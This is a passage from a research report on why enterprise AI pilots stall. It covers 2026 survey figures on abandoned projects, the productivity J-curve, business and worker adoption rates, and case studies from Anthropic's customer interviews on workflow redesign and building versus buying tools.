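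Interviews about failures might easily miss the last condition. In the invoice pilot, the assistant could save clerks time but give buyers extra work, because buyers would have to record every order change properly. They would have little reason to cooperate. Still, the observation covers only one company, and most of it took place before companies had language models to deploy.

### What the 2026 surveys add

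SnapLogic's survey, published in November 2026, found that 54% of firms had abandoned AI agent projects because the business value was unclear. *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* (Hale, 2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar, described this in its headline as "unclear goals", which is a different problem. The manufacturer could have a clear goal, such as paying every invoice within five days, and still not know whether reaching it would be worth $150,000 a year.

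The 54% is also a share of firms, not projects. If every firm had run five agent projects, each equally likely to end this way, firms would have had to abandon only about one project in seven for this reason:

1 − (6/7)⁵ ≈ 0.54

The 54% figure suggests that unclear value is a common problem. In the same survey, 48% said they struggled or expected to struggle to measure the return on agents, and half felt pressure to keep investing even when the business case was hard to prove. But Bacudo gives no matching figures for firms that dropped projects because of errors, security or poor data, so the 54% doesn't show that unclear value was the main reason.

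*AI Rollback* (2026), a news report on research by the AI company CambrianEdge.ai, says that 18% of organizations had abandoned or rolled back AI projects after quality failures and difficulties with adoption, and that 62% had no defined process for reviewing AI-generated work. Comparing the 18% with the 54% doesn't show which reason is more common, because the surveys asked different people about different things, and one covered only agents.

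The companies behind these surveys tend to find, or at least recommend, what they sell:

| Company | What it sells | Main finding or advice |
|---|---|---|
| SnapLogic | Software that connects applications, data and agents | Connect AI to the right data and applications |
| Denodo | Data management software | Firms struggle with data security and access |
| Pega | Workflow software | Successful firms rethink their processes first |
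| ActivTrak | Software that monitors employees' computer use | Few workers use AI much |
| CambrianEdge.ai | AI software | Firms lack structured collaboration between people and AI |

All five could be right, since one pilot can have several of these problems. But a company that sells data software is likely to ask many questions about data, and survey respondents can only report problems they are asked about. SnapLogic's headline figure is a little more believable because "unclear business value" doesn't obviously advertise anyone's software.

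### What better models can and cannot fix

A more capable model would remove some of the invoice pilot's problems and leave others almost untouched:

| Problem | How much a better model helps | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on unusual invoices | A lot | Show that the remaining errors are rare enough |
| Forgetting corrections | A lot | Decide which corrections should become rules |
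| Old accounting software | Quite a lot, since agents can write connecting code or use the same screens as a clerk | Grant access and maintain the connection |
| Poor records | Somewhat, for example by spotting duplicate suppliers | Supply facts that nobody wrote down |
| Running cost | It depends, since a better model may need fewer retries but cost more to use | Set a limit and forecast spending |
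| Wrong problem or unclear value | A little, by helping to analyze the process | Choose a goal and decide what it is worth |
| No owner | Hardly at all | Give someone the job and a budget |
| Legal responsibility | Only indirectly, by making losses rarer | Decide who answers for a wrong payment |

*The Deployment Wall* (2026), a framework by a consultant who puts AI systems into production, similarly forecasts that the barriers will get lower as software platforms handle more of the connections themselves, but will not disappear. The consultant based the framework mainly on professional experience, so it is an informed opinion rather than the result of a test.

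AI has become better at the technical part. The best score on Zapier's test of office work in business software roughly tripled between Fable 5 and the leading models of November 2026. Agents can also keep notes between sessions, so NANDA's complaint about memory fits the tools of early 2025 better than current ones. A firm that dropped an invoice pilot in 2024 because the AI misread documents or forgot instructions has a good reason to try again.

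It's harder to find evidence that these improvements have changed why pilots stop. In the SnapLogic survey, 90% said they trust, or would trust, agents' output, and 77% said agents have, or would have, full or extensive access to the data and systems they need. The 90% may include people who have never relied on an agent, because it counts those who "would trust" one. Firms now seem to worry more about value and cost than about whether AI works, but it's unclear whether this is new without an earlier survey that asked the same questions.

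Other evidence suggests that trust is still a problem. Rike and Buchanan (2026) write in their newsletter piece *The Six Challenges of Agentic AI and How to Overcome Them* that only 5% of enterprises have an agent in production with a meaningful return, and that this has little to do with model quality. However, the headline of the article they link to describes the 5% as firms that trust their agents enough to ship them. If a lack of trust holds the other firms back, model quality may matter a great deal.

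The SnapLogic survey also ended in early August 2026, before the strongest current models came out. The number of abandoned pilots might not fall even if AI improves quickly, because firms will use better agents to attempt harder projects. A company that has automated invoice matching might next try using an agent to negotiate with suppliers. The most useful evidence would come from firms that repeat a failed pilot with a new model and change nothing else.

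### The productivity J-curve

A system that reaches production may still show no return for a year or more. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) offers an explanation that economists often apply to AI. Technologies with many uses, such as computers, need a lot of supporting investment in training, data and new ways of working. Accounts usually record this spending as an immediate cost but don't record what it creates as an asset. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and rises later, roughly in the shape of a J.

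Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces $10 million of output a year. It moves three of them from their normal work to cleaning up supplier records and redesigning the payment process. Output falls to $9.7 million, and measured productivity falls by 3%. If the new process is worth $300,000 to the firm, the firm has lost nothing, because the three employees produced something of equal value that isn't counted as output.

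The next year they return to their old work, and the better process raises output to $10.4 million. Measured productivity rises by 7%, which overstates the improvement because output is only 4% above its starting level. Part of that 4% is also a return on the earlier year's work.

These hidden investments can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that including those related to computer hardware and software raises US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figures. Software accounted for more of the difference than hardware. In 2018 they found that the effect of AI was still small but growing. Their results make a delay plausible for generative AI, but they don't show whether a particular AI project will pay off.

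*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites some direct evidence of the pattern from US Census Bureau data on early industrial AI. Most firms had short-term disruptions to production, followed by medium-term improvements. The delay may be a different length in an accounts department, because giving staff an AI assistant is quite different from adding AI to a factory.

One objection to the J-curve is that it can excuse any lack of results, because a firm with low returns can always be described as still at the bottom of the curve. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls the J-curve the "definitive answer" to where AI's returns are, and says that the lag can last 20 to 30 years for major technologies. With a lag that long, no result from the first three years of generative AI could count against the theory.

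*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of US banks, shows how flexible the idea of a J-curve can become. It dates adoption from the quarter in which a bank first mentioned generative AI in its official filings. Compared with what it would otherwise have been, banks' return on assets was about 0.10 percentage points lower in the quarter before adoption and 0.30 points higher in the quarter of adoption. The paper interprets the earlier decline as the cost of preparing for AI and calls the pattern a J-curve.

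A technology is unlikely to transform a bank's profits in the quarter when the bank first mentions it. Banks may be more eager to write about AI when business is improving. If a dip before adoption and a dip after it both count as a J-curve, the term can describe almost any recovery.

A firm that abandons a pilot has paid the early costs in the J-curve and given up the later gains, so some firms may stop too soon. A firm near the bottom of the curve and a firm with a useless tool can look the same in the accounts, so it helps to track other figures. If the invoice assistant is going to raise profit, clerks should be correcting a smaller share of invoices, and payments should speed up, well before profit rises. If neither happens within the first year, continuing the pilot is hard to justify.

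A fair test needs a deadline set in advance. Despite its 20-to-30-year lag, the AITG paper provides one for individual firms. It forecasts that costs will be concentrated in the first 12 to 18 months and that value will emerge between months 24 and 42, so a system launched in January 2024 should show its gains between January 2026 and July 2027. The theory also predicts that firms that invested in training and new processes will eventually do better than similar firms that bought the same AI without that investment.

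Testing that prediction requires a comparison group, and firms that choose to adopt AI may have been better run to begin with. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes a way around this. It starts from a simple formula:

productivity = baseline + A × δ(u) × h(t − a)

A is 1 if a firm has adopted AI and 0 otherwise. δ(u) is the firm's long-run gain from using AI with intensity u, and h is the share of that gain that has arrived by year t if the firm adopted AI in year a. The study compares firms by how much exposed work their employees did before generative AI existed. Firms could not have chosen that mix of work in response to generative AI, so the comparison is less distorted by which firms decided to adopt it.

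In this formula h rises from 0 to 1, which allows for a delay but not an initial loss. A test of the full J-curve would have to let h fall below zero in the first years and check whether it does. Exposed firms may also differ from other firms in ways besides exposure, such as how much rising interest rates hurt them, as exposed occupations do. But if firms with highly exposed work and heavy spending on training and data showed no more productivity growth than comparable firms after several years, the J-curve would no longer be a good explanation for their lack of returns.

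## How widely is AI in production use, and what do working deployments share?

About one in five US firms uses AI, and about two in five US workers use generative AI in a given week, but it saves only about 2% of all working hours. These figures don't directly measure production use. A firm counts as a user whether it runs an invoice-matching system every day or its owner asked a chatbot to reword an email last week, so the share of firms with an AI system in production is probably below one in five.

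### Firms, workers and hours

The main official source for the United States is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of firms were using AI between December 2025 and May 2026, including 37% of firms with at least 250 employees. A July working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, as summarized by the news site TechInformed, puts the overall share at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026. In late 2025, over 20% of firms said they expected to use AI within six months, so their forecast was fairly accurate.

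In the European Union, the share of businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025, according to the official portal data.europa.eu. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives a range from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The EU average and the US figure look the same but aren't directly comparable, because the EU average excludes firms with fewer than ten employees. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five, and small firms use AI less, so a US figure with the same exclusion would probably be higher.

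The share of workers whose employer uses AI is very different from the share of firms that use it, because a few large firms employ most people. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the US Federal Reserve, shows that firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9% of all firms but have 56.2% of the jobs. If all of these firms used AI and no others did, fewer than 1% of firms would use it, but more than half of workers would have an employer that did.

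The table adds two sources to the surveys that Allen compares. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reweights the Census answers by employment, and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* has the newest figures on hours.

| What the figure counts | Share | Period | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI | 18% | December 2025 | Firms, to the Census Bureau |
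| Workers whose firm used AI | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms, to the Census Bureau |
| Workers whose firm had adopted AI | 78% | November 2025 | Senior executives |
| Workers whose firm used language models | 54% | November 2025 | Senior executives |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% | November 2025 | Workers |
| Workers who used it daily in the past week | 12% | November 2025 | Workers |
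| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 6.3% | April to June 2026 | Workers |
| Working hours saved | 2.2% | April to June 2026 | Workers |

Differences in samples and units, which Allen considers the main reason the surveys disagree, seem to have a smaller effect. Counting workers instead of firms raises the Census figure by 14 points, from 18% to 32%. The remaining 46-point gap is between two figures that both count workers at firms with AI, so most of it must come from the surveys' questions and who answers them. Allen plausibly suggests that firms answering the Census Bureau may think only of substantial uses, while executives may feel pressure to say they have adopted AI.

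Changing the wording of a survey question can change the results a lot. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about AI used "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about use in any business function. Allen's growth figures imply that about 9.6% of firms said yes in September 2025, and by the end of the year 18% did. The writer Poleg warns against reading that jump as pure growth in adoption. Across the change in wording, the share rose by 159% in manufacturing and 47% in professional services, presumably because many manufacturers use AI in the office but not on the production line.

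Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers an even broader question in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*: "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Someone who tried it once last month can reasonably say yes.

The figures for hours come from the same survey, in which 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week by mid-2026. If these users work average hours, the 6.3% of hours assisted by AI comes to about 6.4 hours of a user's 40-hour week:

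0.063 / 0.392 × 40 ≈ 6.4

The same calculation gives about 2.2 hours saved. Without AI, those 6.4 hours of work would have taken about 8.7, so AI cut the time by roughly a quarter. That is about the average saving in the early trials, and half the saving a task needs to count as exposed. But the workers estimated the saving themselves. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people how many more hours they would have needed to finish the same work, and METR's programmers showed how wrong such estimates can be.

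AI use is also limited across most kinds of work. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) measured the share of workers in each occupation who use AI, and the share of people doing each task who use AI for it. Their column for Equitable Growth reports that these shares are at least 20% in over 80% of occupations and for more than 40% of tasks, but reach 50% in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of tasks.

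### Use outside official projects

After a company abandons its invoice-matching pilot, its clerks may still paste difficult invoices into a chatbot every day. A survey of pilots would record the failure but not the clerks' continued use of AI.

The adoption figures allow a rough estimate of how many workers use AI at firms that don't report using it. In November 2025, 35% of workers had used generative AI for their job in the past week, but only 32% worked at firms that reported using AI to the Census Bureau. Even if everyone at those firms had used it, the remaining 3% of workers must have used it at firms that hadn't reported any AI use. If only half of the workers at reporting firms had used it, 19% of all workers, or more than half of users, would have been at firms that hadn't reported any.

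Allen doubts that unapproved use explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives themselves report high adoption. That argument holds if the executives' 78% is right. If the Census figure is closer to the truth, a lot of AI use happens without the firm counting it. Some Census respondents may not know what their colleagues do, and about one in ten says so.

Employees also have reasons to keep quiet about how they use AI. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese article about interviews that Anthropic conducted at its customers' companies, describes a paralegal who expected to lose his job when two partners called him in to discuss his AI use. They wanted to learn how he wrote his prompts, because his letters were better than his colleagues', but he didn't want to share his methods. An executive at another company found that employees wouldn't say how much time AI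 saved them because they wanted to keep the ten hours a week for walking their dogs. Their productivity per hour worked rose a lot, but the gain would never appear in the company's measured returns.

### What Anthropic's customers reported

These stories come from *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a report that Anthropic published in November 2026. (Microsoft's earlier study of Copilot conversations has the same title but is unrelated.) The report draws on 66 interviews at 58 US companies, all Anthropic customers. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, the researchers chose the companies for variety, from new AI companies to trucking firms and century-old businesses, and did not try to make the sample representative.

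The researchers sorted the companies' uses of AI by their main benefit. Where interviewees had said whether a use paid off, 55% of uses raised output, 19% cut costs and 7% benefited employees. The other 19% had no effect or an unconfirmed one. The benefit to employees was almost always less tedious work, and only 1% of uses gave them more time off.

The 81% figure is not a success rate for AI deployments, because companies that had tried Claude and dropped it were unlikely to be in the sample, and a manager's report that AI raised output doesn't show that revenue or profit rose. The breakdown is more useful as a guide to the kinds of benefit to expect. Faisal reports that about half of the output-raising uses sped up or extended existing work, while the rest improved products and services or created new ones. Exposure scores estimate how much AI could speed up existing tasks, so they would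 miss much of the benefit from better or new products and services.

In *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026), two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described laying off someone whose position they had eliminated. Most of the reduction came from companies that expected to grow without the extra staff they would once have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies hired more, mainly to roll out AI tools. These findings match the payroll evidence of weaker hiring without more layoffs, and what British executives expected in *Firm Data on AI*.

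The small number of layoffs excludes contractors, though. Huxiu reports that nine companies cut outside contracts for work such as software development, customer service and legal services. One financial company dropped more than 100 overseas data and development contractors. Another five companies dismissed employees who firmly refused to use AI, which is also different from automating their jobs.

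### Does redesigning the work help?

Consultants often advise firms to redesign a whole workflow instead of adding AI to the existing one. The best-known support for this advice is McKinsey's 2025 survey on the state of AI. McKinsey classed about 6% of respondents as high performers because they credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant. These respondents were nearly three times as likely as the others to say their organization had fundamentally redesigned some workflows.

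The correlation between redesigning work and getting value from AI could arise in several ways. Redesign may make AI more valuable, but firms may also redesign work only around tools that have already proved useful. Well-run firms may be better at both. The same person answered both questions, and someone proud of an AI program will tend to describe both the changes and the results as large. The high-performing group is only about 120 of the 1,993 respondents. McKinsey also sells advice on redesigning work, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

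Anthropic found the same pattern in its interviews, which have most of the same problems. The uses that interviewees rated most valuable tended to involve more reorganization. At one construction company, project managers used to phone every site each morning and turn the answers into daily reports for clients. An AI agent now does this, and the managers talk to clients about the more important problems. Other companies merged jobs, so that one employee could follow a product from design to testing. Anthropic had also moved some of its own staff to new work.

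Software development provides better evidence that the rest of the workflow matters. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records of 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Because firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, the study could separate the effect of adoption from trends that affected every firm. AI assistants and agents both raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output and employment changed less than those gains would suggest.

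With agents, the reason was code review, which took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. A team that can write 50 changes a week but review only 30 will release at most 30. A firm in this position would probably gain more from changing how it reviews code than from buying a faster agent. Chen and Stratton show that review is the problem, but they don't test whether a particular redesign solves it.

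### Buying, building and starting small

The advice to buy AI tools instead of building them usually relies on the NANDA report, in which tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33%. The sample was small, and the comparison is weak evidence that buying causes the higher rate, because firms don't choose between the two at random. They can often buy a product for a common problem but may have to build one for an unusual problem, and unusual problems are probably harder to solve.

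That alone could produce the whole gap. Suppose 80% of easy projects and 20% of hard ones succeed, whether the firm buys or builds. If 78% of the bought tools but only 22% of the built ones are for easy problems, the success rates are:

bought: 0.78 × 0.8 + 0.22 × 0.2 ≈ 0.67

built: 0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.2 ≈ 0.33

In this example, a firm with a hard problem gains nothing by buying.

The cost argument for buying is stronger when a suitable product exists. In Anthropic's interviews, the operations director of a large law firm planned to have AI write a hiring dashboard but dropped the idea because ready-made software cost only $30 to $100 a month. At $40 an hour, even $100 a month pays for only 30 hours of work a year, and maintaining the firm's own dashboard could easily take that long.

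But AI has made building software much cheaper since NANDA's interviews in early 2025. Of around 100 pieces of AI-built software that Anthropic's researchers could classify, 80% automated work people had been doing by hand, and 20% replaced existing software. So employees seem to build tools mostly for work that had no software before, where the alternative is often to have no tool.

Another piece of advice is to start with a narrow back-office task. NANDA's best performers reported savings on outsourcing and outside agencies, and nine of Anthropic's customers had cut such contracts too. These savings stand out partly because they are easy to measure. A canceled contract lowers costs by a known amount, while an hour saved in sales may not lead to another sale. The back office could therefore look like a better starting point than it is, especially since Anthropic's customers mentioned higher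 output almost three times as often as lower costs.

Starting with a narrow project also seems to conflict with redesigning whole jobs. A firm could do both by first using a small project to learn what AI gets wrong, then changing people's roles. This approach seems sensible and fits the Stanford observation that narrowly scoped AI projects did better at one fashion company, but no study here compares it with starting on a larger scale.

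### Should front-line staff lead?

Front-line employees know which parts of their work waste time, and many can now build their own tools. Anthropic's interviewees included a former airport operations manager who had made vehicle-tracking software. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had never programmed before, built a program to monitor filtration rates and learned from Claude that it was written in Python.

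Even projects led by senior management often need the experts whose work they aim to automate, because those experts have to write the instructions and judge the results. One employee compared cooperating with such a project to building their own coffin.

Leaving AI to enthusiastic staff also has drawbacks, and it often creates work for other people. Interviewees used the term "Claude grenade" for long AI-written text that someone hands to a colleague to deal with. One employee sent the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions. Writing them may have taken seconds, but the IT team had to work out what the sender wanted. The sender saves time and leaves the checking to the recipient. Someone also has to maintain the filtration program if the inspector leaves.

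The interviews didn't compare similar projects, so they don't show whether projects led by staff or by managers succeed more often. They do suggest that who benefits matters, because employees will keep a shortcut to themselves if revealing it means getting more work or losing their jobs. Only 7% of reported uses mainly benefit employees, so many have little reason to share.

### A tool that stayed and a feature that didn't

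One of Anthropic's customers introduced an AI agent that checks documents against the company's approval rules. Managers hoped each reviewer would get through twice as many documents and the company could cut the next year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Neely says the company made the cut, while Huxiu describes it as a goal.

The agent worked well enough, but not all the reviewers got faster. Some now finished a document in two minutes, while others still took more than ten. Managers struggled to persuade people to take on twice the work and considered offering gift cards.

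The hiring plan depended on that extra work. Suppose the company had 100 reviewers and expected twice as many documents the next year. It would normally hire 100 more. If it hires only ten, each of the 110 reviewers has to handle about 82% more documents than before. The company saves nothing when reviewers finish early unless they use the time to review more documents.

An equipment manufacturer gave up on a different use of AI even though the technology worked. AI had easily translated the company's product interface into ten languages, but nobody at the company could provide customer support in those languages.

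Both companies are anonymous, and the published accounts don't include costs or what happened later, so they are weaker evidence than accounts from a named company would be. The manufacturer's problem may be easier to solve now because an AI agent could answer support questions in all ten languages. The company would still need a way to check answers that none of its employees can read.
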